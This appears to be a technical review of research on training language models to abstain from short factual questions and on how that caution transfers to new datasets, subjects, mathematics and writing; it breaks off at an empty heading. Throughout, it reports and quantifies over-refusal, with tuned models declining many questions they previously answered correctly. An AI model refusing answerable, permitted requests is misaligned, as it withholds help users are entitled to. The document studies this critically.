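# How abstention trained on short factual questions spreads to other tasks and domains

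## How models are trained to decline, and which transfer is wanted

A language model learns to continue text by training on a very large body of writing, and it stores a good deal of factual information in the process. In closed-book question answering, the model is asked for a fact, such as a name or a date, and has only this stored information to draw on, with no documents or search tool. A model that lacks the answer will often give one anyway. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked an open model three times for Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to respond only if it knew, and got three wrong dates. They attribute such errors partly to the way tests are scored. Most tests of language models award a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so a guess can gain a point but never lose one. A developer who optimises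 a model for such tests therefore optimises it to guess.

Abstention here means declining to answer because the answer is unknown or does not exist. Developers usually train it on short factual questions, because a program can mark the replies. Researchers disagree about how this training affects a model's behaviour on other tasks and in other domains. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) concluded that the ability to refuse is a "meta-skill" that generalises to other tasks. Others have found that the same sort of training lowers mathematics scores, shortens long answers, or makes models decline questions they could have answered. Part of the difficulty is that "the refusals carried over" can describe a success or a side effect, and telling them apart requires a few definitions.

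### The training recipe

The usual method, refusal-aware tuning, starts from a set of factual questions with reference answers. The developer has the model answer each question one or more times, then compares the replies with the reference to sort the questions into known and unknown. The developer gives each unknown question a new target reply, such as "I don't know" or a statement of uncertainty, and keeps a correct answer for each known one. Fine-tuning on the whole set then makes each target reply more probable given its question. R-Tuning applies this method with a single reply per question. *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses ten sampled replies per question to build its "Idk" datasets.

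The labels have to come from the model being trained, because models differ in which questions they can answer. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat, a small chat model from Meta, on labels derived from two other companies' models. It answered 18% and 9% of test questions correctly, compared with 29% when trained on its own labels. The datasets from the other models also contained more refusals, so the mismatch may not explain the whole drop.

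The training target also depends on where the developer draws the line between known and unknown, even when the model's stored knowledge is the same. Suppose a model is asked ten times in which year the Suez Canal opened and gives the right answer, 1869, seven times. If one correct reply is enough, the question counts as known and the target is "1869". If all ten replies must be correct, the question counts as unknown and the target is a refusal. If only one reply is sampled, as in R-Tuning, the question has a 70% chance of being labelled "sure" and a 30% chance of being labelled "unsure".

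Cheng and colleagues used ten out of ten as their default cut-off. At that cut-off, 55% of their test questions, from the trivia collection TriviaQA, count as unknown to Llama-2-7b-chat. They also built datasets at every cut-off from one in ten upwards and found that a stricter cut-off produces more refusal labels, and that a model trained on those labels declines more. They also report that a stricter cut-off makes the model more truthful, measured by adding the questions it answers correctly to the unknown questions it declines. Some of that gain is probably an artefact, because a stricter cut-off moves questions into the unknown class, where declining them counts as a success.

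The strict rule can also train the model to decline a question that it would answer correctly by default. The rule is based on ten randomly sampled replies, but in most of Cheng and colleagues' tests the model takes the most probable continuation at each step. For the Suez Canal question, this would very likely produce the correct answer, 1869, even though the strict rule trains the model to decline.

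Zhang and colleagues also tried a variant that sorts questions without reference answers. They sampled ten replies per question, measured how much the replies disagreed, and labelled the half of the questions with the most disagreement as unsure. The cut-off therefore depends on the dataset the developer uses. A question with nine matching replies out of ten could be labelled unsure in an easy dataset, while a question with only four could avoid that label in a hard one.

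### Unknown questions, unanswerable questions and safety refusals

The word "refusal" covers several reasons a model might decline to answer. The survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) separates three: the query has no answer, the model's confidence in its response is too low, or the query or response conflicts with human values. Only the last is a safety refusal. A model that will not explain how to make a nerve agent may well have the explanation stored, but developers train it to withhold the explanation because of the harm it could cause. Safety refusals come from different training data and serve a different purpose, so this report does not count them as abstention.

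The difference between unknown and unanswerable questions is easier to miss. An unknown question has an answer that this particular model lacks, while an unanswerable question can't be answered by anyone as posed, because it rests on a false premise, concerns an invented entity or leaves out something essential. A larger model may have the answer to an unknown question, but no amount of stored information would let it answer an unanswerable one. A model can also often detect an unanswerable question from its wording, without estimating how reliable its own memory is.

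Researchers often don't separate the two. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of abstention on questions that lack a direct answer, instructs its automatic judge to accept as an abstention either an admission of ignorance or a reply that points out what is wrong with the question. That is reasonable for counting abstentions, but it doesn't show what prompted them. The two are also mixed in a prompt printed in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which tells the model to answer factual questions only if its probability of being correct exceeds a stated number. The prompt gives two demonstrations. One asks for the capital of France, and the reply is "Paris". The other asks which integer an unspecified person privately chose yesterday, and the reply is "IDK". Both suit a threshold of 10% as well as one of 95%, so they show the model how to word a refusal but not at what confidence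 to start refusing.

### The decision rule

Where to start refusing depends on what a mistake costs. Let a right answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ, and let p be the probability that the model's answer is right. The expected score from answering is then

p − λ(1 − p),

which is greater than zero exactly when p > λ/(1 + λ). The model should answer above that value and decline below it. The value λ/(1 + λ) is the abstention threshold. It is 0 when mistakes cost nothing, one half when λ = 1, 75% when λ = 3 and 90% when λ = 9.

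Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, credits the rule to work by Chow in 1970. Kalai and colleagues choose the threshold t first, derive the penalty t/(1 − t) from it, and propose that test designers state both in the question. (Their preprint gives a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, a misprint for 3.) *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), an evaluation of systems that retrieve documents before they answer, sets the penalty at 4, which gives a threshold of 80%.

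The rule requires a number p. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) defines p as the expected accuracy over all the replies a model might give to the question, estimates it as the share of correct replies in a sample, and requires the model's confidence to equal it. Refusal-aware tuning uses the same sampling to produce its labels, so we can calculate the penalty that a given labelling rule implies. Suppose ten replies are sampled, each correct with probability p, independently of the others. If a question is labelled for answering only when all ten are correct, the probability of that label is p¹⁰, which reaches one half at p = 0.933. If one correct reply is enough, the probability is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰, which reaches one half at p = 0.067. A model that learned the labels perfectly and always followed the more probable one would switch from refusing to answering at these values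 of p.

| Rule for counting a question as known | Target when 7 of 10 replies are right | Value of p at which refusing gives way to answering | Penalty λ with the same threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of ten replies right | the answer | 7% | 0.07 |
| One reply, and it is right | the answer, with a chance of 7 in 10 | 50% | 1 |
| All ten replies right | a refusal | 93% | 14 |

The strict rule suits a user for whom one mistake outweighs nearly fourteen right answers. That may be true of some medical or legal uses, but not of a quiz or an ordinary exam, where the penalty λ for a wrong answer is 0 and declining never raises the score. Developers who choose the ten-out-of-ten rule seldom think of it as setting a penalty, but the fine-tuned model may apply that penalty to every later task.

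### Discrimination and threshold

Abstention depends on discrimination and a threshold, and either can carry over to a new task without the other. Discrimination is how well the model's inclination to decline separates the questions it would get wrong from those it would get right. The threshold is how strong that inclination must be before the model declines, and where it should sit depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If a model discriminates well on the new task but has a poorly placed threshold, a change of instruction or a little more training may move it. If the model discriminates no better than chance, its refusals will be uninformative at any threshold.

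In the experiments in Moon, how often models declined depended more on how the prompt was worded than on the threshold it stated. The experiments cover twelve versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, all on short factual questions. At a stated threshold of 75%, the models declined 20% of the questions on average. Moon then added one line to the prompt, telling the model to reply only with its answer or with "I abstain", and the rate rose to 91%, so most of these refusals were a response to the wording. With that line in place, raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have raised it. Moon acknowledges that the rate had little room left to rise, but without the added line it had plenty of room, and the higher threshold still lowered it by 5.5 points.

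Moon also tested having a program apply the threshold instead of the model. Each model answered every question and then estimated the probability that its answer was right. The program adjusted this estimate using a correction fitted on marked questions, and released the answer only if the adjusted probability exceeded the threshold. When the correction was fitted on questions of the same kind, the program released 46% of the answers at a threshold of 50%, and 4% at 90%. With the "I abstain" prompt, the models had answered between 7% and 9% of the questions at every threshold. The program scored clearly better at the 50% threshold, but when Moon compared the two methods at equal numbers of answered questions, neither was clearly better at choosing which ones to answer. The gain therefore most likely came from a better cutoff.

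That placement transferred poorly, even between two datasets of short factual questions. When Moon fitted the correction on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, the procedure released 29% of the answers at a threshold of 75% and scored worse than never answering. It was too cautious when fitted on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA. The correction never reverses the order of two questions, so refitting it on other data changes only the point at which answers begin to pass.

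Moon fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo 3 to follow a stated threshold, using TriviaQA questions with thresholds of 50% and 90%. The model answered 31% of the questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at 30%, a more lenient threshold absent from the training data. A version trained at four thresholds did answer fewer questions as the threshold rose, but this result rests on a single training run. That version also failed a test, fixed beforehand, of whether its individual decisions matched the training rule at thresholds it had not seen.

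For the same reason, a high refusal rate on unanswerable questions establishes little. Zhang and colleagues report that their models refused between 87% and 99% of the questions in three such collections, while the untuned models, even with explicit permission to refuse, answered most of them. Fine-tuning clearly changed the models' behavior, but a model that declines everything would score 100% on the same collections. They contain no question on which a refusal could be a mistake, so they can't be used to test whether a model refuses the right questions or refuses at a sensible level of doubt. Cheng and colleagues prompted the original Llama-2-7b-chat, with no further training, to say "I don't know" when it did not know. It declined 92% of the questions about artificially created entities, but only about 54% of the TriviaQA questions that counted as unknown to it.

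### Measures

The answer rate is the share of questions that the model attempts, and selective accuracy is its accuracy on those questions. If c is the share of all questions answered correctly and r is the share refused, the answer rate is 1 − r and selective accuracy is c/(1 − r). Both measures are needed because models with the same answer rate can differ in selective accuracy. Suppose two models each answer 400 of 1,000 questions correctly when forced to answer all of them, and each then declines 300, giving both an answer rate of 70%. One declines at random and loses 120 correct answers, so its selective accuracy is 40%, the same as its accuracy when forced to answer everything. The other loses only 30 correct answers and reaches 53%.

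Selective accuracy has its own weakness, since a model can raise it by declining more questions. For example, Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on ten-out-of-ten labels. On held-out TriviaQA questions, the fine-tuned model answered 28.6% correctly and 6.0% wrongly, and it declined the rest. That gives an answer rate of about 35% and a selective accuracy of about 83%. But 19.2% of the test questions were ones that the model had answered correctly ten times out of ten before the training and now declined. These were about 43% of the test questions it had reliably answered before. The test questions were of the same kind as the training questions, so this loss did not require any transfer.

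*Alignment for Honesty* (2023) measures this loss with an over-conservativeness score, which is how often a trained model declines questions it should have been able to answer before training. A prudence score measures how often the model declines questions that it does not know or answers incorrectly. The paper combines the two into an honesty score, the average of prudence and one minus over-conservativeness. A model that always declines and one that never declines both score one half, as they should.

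Average precision uses a model's confidence to measure discrimination. It is computed by ranking all the answers from most to least confident, noting at each correct answer what share of the answers so far were correct, and averaging those shares. If five ranked answers are right, right, wrong, right, wrong, the shares at the three correct answers are 1, 1 and 3/4, and the average precision is 0.92. In the reverse order, it is 0.53. The measure has two drawbacks for studying transfer. It ranks answers by confidence, so the model need not decline anything. It also depends on how many answers are right, so it will tend to differ between an easy and a hard dataset even if discrimination is the same. Zhang and colleagues report an average precision of about 25% for their smallest model on MMLU, a test with four options per question. A model that guessed at random and ranked its guesses at random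 would score about the same.

Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, define the Refusal Index as Spearman's rank correlation, across questions, between the probability that a model refuses a question and the probability that it gets the question wrong. The index is 1 when both probabilities rank the questions in the same order and about 0 when refusals are unrelated to errors. The error probability has to be the one under forced answering, since otherwise every refusal would count as an error and some correlation would be automatic. These probabilities are rarely available, so Pan and colleagues estimate the index from two passes over the same questions, one in which the model may refuse and one in which it has to answer the questions it refused. This gives four counts, the numbers of right and wrong answers for the questions the model had refused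 and for those it had not.

The estimate then assumes that each question has two hidden scores, one for the tendency to refuse and one for the tendency to err, which follow a bivariate normal distribution after a suitable rescaling. The model refuses when the refusal score passes one threshold and errs when the error score passes another. The observed rates of refusal and error determine both thresholds, leaving only the correlation ρ between the scores to estimate. Pan and colleagues choose the ρ that makes the four counts most probable and convert it into the rank correlation with the formula (6/π) arcsin(ρ/2).

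The Refusal Index is claimed to stay stable when a model merely becomes more or less cautious. Pan and colleagues tested this on five models with four increasingly cautious prompts. Between the least and most cautious prompts, selective accuracy changed on average by about half of its mean value, and the index by 7% of its own. The average slightly understates how much the index changed, because increases and decreases cancel out; for Google's Gemma-3-12B, it changed by 42%. The index was still the most stable measure they compared. However, it does not measure the threshold for declining, so a model can have an excellent index and still decline far too often. It also requires reference answers, so it cannot be computed from unanswerable questions alone. Pan and colleagues warn against using it for safety refusals or non-factual tasks.

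### Which transfer is wanted

Transfer is wanted when a model trained to abstain also declines questions it would get wrong on a new task, at a threshold that suits that task. If the training also makes the model decline when an attempt would have been right or useful, that is collateral over-refusal. Researchers often call the new task "out-of-domain", which can mean new subjects, a new dataset or a new type of task. The desired transfer differs a good deal between these cases.

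When the factual subject changes, discrimination should carry over, and so should the threshold if mistakes are equally harmful, but the refusal rate should vary with how many of the questions the model can answer. Cheng and colleagues report that, under the ten-out-of-ten rule, 45% of the TriviaQA test questions count as known for Llama-2-7b-chat, but only 25% of Natural Questions, a set of real Google search queries. A model that declines more often on the harder set may therefore be right to do so. Judging this requires both the refusal rates and the accuracy the model would have had on the questions it declined.

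What the model has stored matters much less when the user supplies a document. If the document contains the answer, a model that declines because the subject is unfamiliar is misapplying a habit from closed-book questions, where it had to rely on memory. If the document lacks the answer and the user wants replies based on the document, the model should decline even if it could answer from memory. Some evidence suggests that models handle this case poorly without special training. For five models, Pan and colleagues found an average Refusal Index of 0.48 on questions answered from memory, against 0.32 when the document lacked the answer and 0.24 when it contained conflicting answers. The last two figures come from an equal mixture of document questions and memory questions, which supply the reference answers that the document questions lack, so they understate or blur the results for document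 questions alone.

A model rarely knows everything or nothing about what a long answer should contain. Kalai and colleagues note that a biography with any falsehood in it could be counted as an error, but that it would be natural to consider degrees of error. The choice of scoring strongly affects whether refusing looks sensible. Suppose a biography contains twenty independent claims, each 95% likely to be true. The chance that all twenty are true is 36%. If the model should answer only when it is at least 75% confident, it should decline to write the biography when the text is judged as a whole, but write every sentence when each claim is judged separately. Readers mostly want something closer to claim-by-claim judgment. The wanted transfer is therefore for the model to leave out, or express doubt about, the particular claims it is unsure of, and a bare "I don't know" in reply to the whole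 request would be an unwanted side effect.

Abstention has no use in creative writing that makes no factual claim. A sonnet has no reference answer, so there is no probability of being right to compare with a threshold, and any refusal for lack of knowledge is an unwanted side effect of the training. Such refusals could plausibly occur, because a request for a story about an imaginary town names an entity that does not exist, and abstention training rewards refusing factual questions about such entities. Some creative requests do involve facts. Someone who asks for a historical novel may care whether the battle in it took place in the right year, and a doubt about the year is worth mentioning but is not a reason to decline to write the novel.

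Mathematics needs two different behaviours. If a problem says that a train ran for three hours and asks how far it went, the model should point out that the speed is missing, which involves no confidence threshold. If the problem is solvable, the model should compare a threshold with its probability of being right after the working, which may be far from its confidence on first reading. This difference is modest for short factual questions, which need little working. In Moon, the trained OLMo 3 model had to decide whether to abstain before answering. It scored at most 0.022 points per question below a threshold on an estimate also made before answering, and 0.033 to 0.068 below a threshold on an estimate made afterwards. The difference can be much larger for a problem that takes a page of algebra.

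Suppose a model is given 1,000 mathematics problems and would solve 90% of them by working step by step. On first reading, its confidence in each is only 40%, because it learned from factual questions that an answer it cannot produce at once is probably wrong. A right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses λ = 3 points, and declining scores 0, so the model should answer only when its confidence is above 75%. It therefore declines all 1,000 problems and scores 0, when attempting them all would have scored 900 − 300 = 600 points. The threshold was correct for the penalty, but the model applied it to the wrong probability. If 40% had been its real success rate after working through the problems, attempting them all would have scored 400 − 1,800 = −1,400 points, and declining them all would have been the wanted behavior.

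## Transfer between short factual datasets

The claim that refusal is a general skill comes from experiments that Zhang and colleagues ran in 2023 with three small open models, OpenLLaMA-3B, LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B (the numbers give the parameters in billions). They tested the trained models on new subjects, a new dataset and unanswerable questions, and concluded that refusing is a "meta-skill" that does not depend on the task. The evidence partly supports this conclusion, because the models learned to rank their answers by reliability and the ranking held up on new subjects. But the point at which a model stopped answering varied considerably between datasets, both in these experiments and in later ones by other groups, and the model often declined many questions it could have answered.

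### Ranking answers on new subjects

In the main version of Zhang and colleagues' method, the model always gives an answer. Each training example contains the correct answer, even if the model had got the question wrong, followed by a question about whether the model is sure and the reply "I am sure" or "I am unsure". At test time, the model answers first and then states whether it is sure. The researchers combine the probability of "sure" with the probability of the answer into one confidence score. They then compute average precision, which measures how well the score separates correct from incorrect answers without setting a threshold.

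To test transfer to new subjects, the researchers ran separate experiments on two datasets. ParaRel consists of short factual questions in 31 domains, such as which country a named politician is a citizen of. They trained the models on questions from the first 15 domains and used the other 16 as the out-of-domain test. MMLU has four-option questions in 57 subjects, which they divided in the same way. For comparison, they also fine-tuned each model in the ordinary way, on the same questions with correct answers but no statement of certainty, and ranked its answers by probability. Average precision on the new subjects was as follows.

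| Dataset | Model | Refusal-aware tuning (%) | Ordinary tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | OpenLLaMA-3B | 69.41 | 68.42 |
| ParaRel | LLaMA-7B | 74.61 | 78.08 |
| ParaRel | LLaMA-13B | 77.30 | 64.12 |
| MMLU | OpenLLaMA-3B | 24.75 | 26.08 |
| MMLU | LLaMA-7B | 68.69 | 66.38 |
| MMLU | LLaMA-13B | 77.41 | 67.38 |

Refusal-aware tuning scores higher in four of the six comparisons. OpenLLaMA-3B is at chance on MMLU, so its deficit there means little, but LLaMA-7B on ParaRel is a real exception. Both large leads occur at 13 billion parameters, and the one on ParaRel is mostly due to a drop in the score for ordinary tuning. From LLaMA-7B to LLaMA-13B, that score falls by 14 points, while the score for refusal-aware tuning rises by less than 3. The accuracy of the ordinary models barely changed (43% and 42%), so their ranking must have got worse. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to poor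 calibration after ordinary tuning. That may be right, but they report only one figure for each model and don't show how much it would vary if they repeated the training.

Their variant that labels questions by how much ten sampled replies disagree supports the claim better. After this training, LLaMA-7B answered 43% of the questions on new ParaRel subjects correctly and reached an average precision of 76%. A random ranking of the same answers would score about 43%. The researchers also sampled ten answers to every test question from an ordinarily tuned model and used the level of agreement as the confidence. This method did worse in all six tests on new subjects, reaching 72% for LLaMA-7B on ParaRel, though ties may have held it back because ten samples allow only about ten levels of confidence. So the model trained on the disagreement labels had learned something about its own reliability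 that applied to subjects absent from the training.

The ranking of answers by confidence transferred better than the calibration of the scores. On the ParaRel subjects it had trained on, the same LLaMA-7B variant had an average confidence of 71% and an accuracy of 65%. On new subjects, its confidence was 56% and its accuracy 43%, so its overconfidence roughly doubled, from 6 to 13 percentage points. LLaMA-13B's overconfidence also roughly doubled. On MMLU, the gap did not grow. A threshold set on the trained ParaRel subjects would therefore let through too many wrong answers on the new ones, much as Moon found when moving a fitted threshold from TriviaQA to PopQA.

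Zhang and colleagues trained models on a mixture of five datasets (ParaRel, MMLU, HotpotQA, and the fact-checking sets WiCE and FEVER). They then tested the models on a dataset they had not seen in training, the question-answering part of HaluEval, which was built to study false statements by language models. Refusal-aware tuning beat ordinary tuning at every model size, by 1.7, 1.0 and 4.6 points of average precision from smallest to largest. These gains are modest, and the test is not very far from the training data. HaluEval supplies a passage of relevant knowledge with each question, so the model does not have to answer from memory. Three of the five training sets also supply text, and HotpotQA does so in nearly the same form, with a passage followed by a question that often compares two things.

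The researchers add that training on several datasets strengthens the skill. Refusal-aware tuning scored higher on average over all six test sets, but for LLaMA-7B the averages were 69.11% and 68.94%. On the five datasets in the mixture, it scored lower in six of fifteen comparisons, and LLaMA-7B lost about ten points on both MMLU and WiCE. The researchers also don't report how a model trained on a single dataset would have done on HaluEval, and the claim can't be tested without that comparison.

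All the tests have short answers. MMLU includes mathematics, but the model only has to choose a letter, and the researchers did not test free-form mathematics or long writing. They also call the skill "task-agnostic", which is too strong for this range of tasks.

### Collections where every question should be declined

Zhang and colleagues' models refused 87% to 99% of unanswerable questions from three datasets, compared with 1% to 35% when the same models received ordinary tuning instead. FalseQA has 2,365 questions that contradict common sense, such as why mice can catch cats. NEC has 2,078 questions about invented concepts, such as the lifespan of a "Leogoteo" in the wild. The researchers also used 1,032 unanswerable questions from SelfAware.

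Zhang and colleagues left out SelfAware's 2,337 answerable questions, which would have shown whether the models declined because a question had no answer or because they had begun to decline nearly everything. The second explanation is plausible. In a variant of the method that replaces the answers to unknown questions with refusals, OpenLLaMA-3B declined between 98% and 99.9% of the questions in the three collections. OpenLLaMA-3B trained on MMLU with the same variant also declined almost 98% of MMLU questions on new subjects, all of which have an answer. The paper does not state which training data the models in the unanswerable test had seen, so these may be two different versions of OpenLLaMA-3B, but the MMLU result shows that a model can decline this often without recognising unanswerable questions.

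The refusals in this variant also fail to distinguish questions the model can't answer from questions nobody can answer. The researchers took sixteen stock phrases from SelfAware, including "There is much debate" and "It is impossible to know", and used them as target replies for questions the model had merely got wrong. One of the trained models then replied that it was impossible to know where Hippolyte Le Bas died, although he is known to have died in Paris. A user would learn more from "I don't know", which doesn't suggest that looking for the answer is pointless.

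Cheng and colleagues used ALCUNA, a collection with the same limitation. Its questions are about artificial entities, made by altering the attributes of real ones. No model can know the answers, so all 8,857 questions they used call for a refusal. Their trained versions of Llama-2-7b-chat declined between 93% and 99% of them. A prompt alone had already brought the untrained model to 92%, so training had little room to improve on it.

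Refusing is always correct on ALCUNA, so the test cannot reveal over-refusal. A model that declines 98% of all questions scores the same on it as one that declines 98% of questions about invented entities and only 2% of questions about familiar ones. An obvious control would be to ask the same questions about the real entities from which the invented ones derive.

### How many right answers the refusals cost

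Because the tuned model in the replacement variant either answers or declines, we can calculate the share of ParaRel and MMLU questions that the untuned model got right but the tuned model declines. In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues report the share of questions the tuned model answers, the untuned model's accuracy on those questions, and its accuracy on the whole test. Subtracting the product of the first two figures from the third gives this share.

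On new MMLU subjects, for example, the tuned LLaMA-7B answers 12.96% of the questions. The untuned model gets 44.01% of those right, or 5.7% of the whole test. Because the untuned model gets 31.09% of the whole test right, the tuned model abstains on about 82% of the questions that the untuned model answers correctly, or 25.4% of the test. The table shows the same calculation for the two larger models.

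| Test | Model | Questions answered after tuning | Untuned accuracy on these | Untuned accuracy on the declined questions | Untuned model's right answers now declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, trained subjects | LLaMA-7B | 44% | 72% | 11% | 16% |
| ParaRel, new subjects | LLaMA-7B | 28% | 63% | 23% | 49% |
| ParaRel, trained subjects | LLaMA-13B | 44% | 79% | 12% | 17% |
| ParaRel, new subjects | LLaMA-13B | 30% | 69% | 20% | 40% |
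| MMLU, trained subjects | LLaMA-7B | 10% | 41% | 25% | 85% |
| MMLU, new subjects | LLaMA-7B | 13% | 44% | 29% | 82% |
| MMLU, trained subjects | LLaMA-13B | 43% | 56% | 31% | 43% |
| MMLU, new subjects | LLaMA-13B | 48% | 63% | 34% | 37% |

The figure of 82% overstates the loss of knowledge, because a model that knows nothing still gets a quarter of four-option questions right. A rough correction is to assume that LLaMA-7B either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the options. Its overall accuracy of 31% then implies that it knows about 8% of the answers, and its accuracy on the declined questions implies that about 60% of the answers it knows are to questions it declined, which is still a large loss. The same correction gives only about 12% on trained subjects, but this figure is very uncertain because the untuned model's accuracy on those subjects was less than two points above chance.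 The MMLU results for LLaMA-7B therefore can't show how much the change of subject added to the loss.

ParaRel is a better test of transfer because its questions have no answer options, which should make lucky guesses rarer. When the subjects change, the share of right answers that the tuned model declines rises from 17% to 40% for LLaMA-13B and from 16% to 49% for LLaMA-7B. The tuned LLaMA-13B also gets worse at separating questions it can answer from those it can't. On trained subjects, the untuned version is 66 points more accurate on the questions that the tuned version answers than on those it declines. On new subjects, the gap falls to 49 points, which is still far better than chance and shows that the "meta-skill" is real.

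Whether the loss is too high depends on the penalty for a mistake. The untuned LLaMA-13B was right on only 20% of the ParaRel questions that the tuned version declined on new subjects. If a right answer earns one point and a mistake loses one, answering all of them would have lost points, although some were surely worth answering. The range of penalties for which the training helps can be narrow. On new MMLU subjects, the LLaMA-7B tuned to abstain is right on 56% of the few questions it answers, while the ordinarily tuned version answers everything and is right on 39%. The model tuned to abstain scores higher when a mistake loses more than about 0.56 points. Above 1.25 points, a model that never answers scores higher than either.

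The appendix also compares the replacement procedure with an alternative. In the second half of training, the alternative computes the error of the model's prediction against both the correct answer and a refusal, and trains on whichever error is smaller. This pushes the model further towards the reply it was already closer to giving. On trained ParaRel subjects, LLaMA-7B answers 44% of the questions under one procedure and 42% under the other, with 86% accuracy in both cases. On new subjects, it answers 28% with 70% accuracy under the replacement procedure, and 49% with 56% accuracy under the alternative. A developer who looked only at the trained subjects could not have told the two models apart or predicted which would be more cautious on new ones.

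### From TriviaQA to Natural Questions

Several groups have since trained on TriviaQA and tested on Natural Questions. Both are closed-book collections of short factual questions, so the change of dataset is very small.

Cheng and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b-chat on TriviaQA questions under the ten-out-of-ten rule. Among questions that counted as unknown to the original model, the fine-tuned model declined 84% in TriviaQA and 72% in Natural Questions. The original model, when only prompted to say "I don't know", had declined 54% and 55%. The gain from training was therefore a little over half as large on Natural Questions as on TriviaQA. Training also lowered the share of all Natural Questions items answered correctly from 19.8% to 15.9%.

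The researchers separate mistaken refusals from wrong answers only for TriviaQA, so it is hard to say how many of the refusals on Natural Questions were mistaken. The original model answered 24.65% of the questions correctly ten times out of ten, while the fine-tuned model answered only 15.93% correctly. The fine-tuned model therefore refused or wrongly answered at least 35% of the questions the original model reliably got right.

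Cheng and colleagues take the results as evidence that refusal generalises, based on the truthful rate, which counts both correct answers and correct refusals. On Natural Questions, a model can have a high truthful rate however much it over-refuses. Because 75.35% of the questions count as unknown, a model that declined every question would have a truthful rate of 75.35%, higher than the 72.3% reached by the best trained model.

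The clearest case of wanted transfer in the study is a version of the model trained with reinforcement learning, in which a separate model scored its replies and training favoured the high-scoring ones. On Natural Questions, it answered 23.1% of the questions correctly and correctly refused 42.1%, compared with 19.8% and 41.7% for the prompted original. A change of threshold alone would not normally improve both figures. The transfer is easy to miss because this version has the lowest truthful rate of the five trained versions and also comes last on ALCUNA, and a model can score higher on both measures by declining more.

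Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Refine Knowledge of Large Language Models via Adaptive Contrastive Learning*, repeated the plain fine-tuning on TriviaQA with two models. Their result for Mistral-7B-Instruct illustrates the problem with the truthful rate. On Natural Questions, the model answered 23.6% of the questions correctly when prompted to admit ignorance and 4.8% after fine-tuning, yet its truthful rate rose from 44.4% to 70.2%. It lost four fifths of its right answers, compared with about two fifths on TriviaQA.

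For Llama-2-7b-chat, the replication closely matches Cheng and colleagues on TriviaQA, with 28.0% correct answers against their 28.6%. On Natural Questions the results differ widely. The replication reports 32.8% correct answers and 27.5% correct refusals, while Cheng and colleagues report 15.9% and 54.0%. The two groups used different learning rates and numbers of passes through the data, and perhaps these differences greatly affect transfer but not the TriviaQA results. However, the 32.8% figure is suspicious. In another group's tests, the untuned model got only 29.3% right when it answered every question, and a model that declines more than a quarter of them is unlikely to do better.

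Li and colleagues also varied the labelling in their own method, which trains the model to move its internal representation of a question towards that of a good reply and away from that of a bad one. A TriviaQA question receives "I don't know" as its good reply if the model's accuracy on it is below a cut-off, and they raised that cut-off. The model answered 29.8% of Natural Questions correctly with a cut-off of 50%, 21.8% with 70%, and 13.5% with 90%. The share of right answers on TriviaQA also fell, from 42.7% to 15.7%. The caution that the developer builds into the labels evidently carries over to a dataset the model has not trained on.

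Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, tested transfer from TriviaQA to Natural Questions and from MMLU to ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. They compared plain refusal-aware tuning with CRaFT, their own version, which filters the training data to reduce over-refusal. Both methods used training data with four refusals for every answer, and the test prompt told the tuned models to say "I don't know" when they did not know the answer. These conditions encourage refusal, so the amount of refusal is unsurprising, and where it occurred matters more.

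On ARC-Challenge, abstention was reasonably well targeted but infrequent. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meta's small 2024 chat model, got 80.6% of the questions right before tuning. After plain tuning, it answered 96% of the questions and got 83% of those right. With CRaFT, it answered 87% and got 85% of those right.

Before tuning, the same model answered every question in Natural Questions and got 40.3% right. After plain refusal-aware tuning, it declined 57% of the questions and got 40.2% of the rest right. This lack of improvement would be expected if the model had declined questions at random. But the tuning may also have made its answers worse, in which case the refusals could have been informative and offset the damage. Ordinary fine-tuning on TriviaQA, with no refusals in the data, left the model with a selective accuracy of only 30% on Natural Questions under the same prompt. Making the refusal-tuned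 model answer the questions it declined would show which explanation is right.

With a prompt and no tuning, Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 31.1% of Natural Questions correctly and 38.6% incorrectly. Plain tuning reduced these figures to 17.2% and 25.6%, and CRaFT reduced them to 19.0% and 27.5%. If a right answer earns one point and declining earns zero, the untuned model that answers every question scores best when the penalty for a wrong answer is below about 0.44 points. The prompted model scores best between 0.44 and 0.81 points, and above that it is better to decline every question. Neither tuned model scores best at any penalty. CRaFT did help the older Llama-2-7b-chat, giving the best score on Natural Questions for penalties between about 0.3 and 0.7 points. One reason for the difference may be that the newer model was already better at following the prompt.

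Zhu and colleagues object to both average precision and the truthful rate, and propose a Truthful Helpfulness Score instead. They define it using the area of a triangle, but it simplifies to c − λw, where c and w are the shares of all questions answered rightly and wrongly, and λ is the untuned model's ratio of right to wrong answers. This is the previous section's scoring rule with the penalty set so that the untuned model scores zero. The untuned model would also score zero if it declined questions at random, which is an advantage over the truthful rate. But the penalty changes with the dataset. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct it is about 0.7 on Natural Questions, 2 on TriviaQA and 4 on ARC-Challenge, so mistakes are penalized most heavily on the dataset where the untuned model makes the fewest. Scores on different datasets are therefore a poor guide to whether the model's caution suits both.

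All these models date from 2023 and 2024 and have at most 13 billion parameters, so the effects may differ in size in current models. Cheng and colleagues also trained a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama-2, which mistakenly refused 11% of all TriviaQA questions, compared with 19% for the 7-billion version. They report no figures for the larger model on Natural Questions.

### Tests with both known and unknown questions

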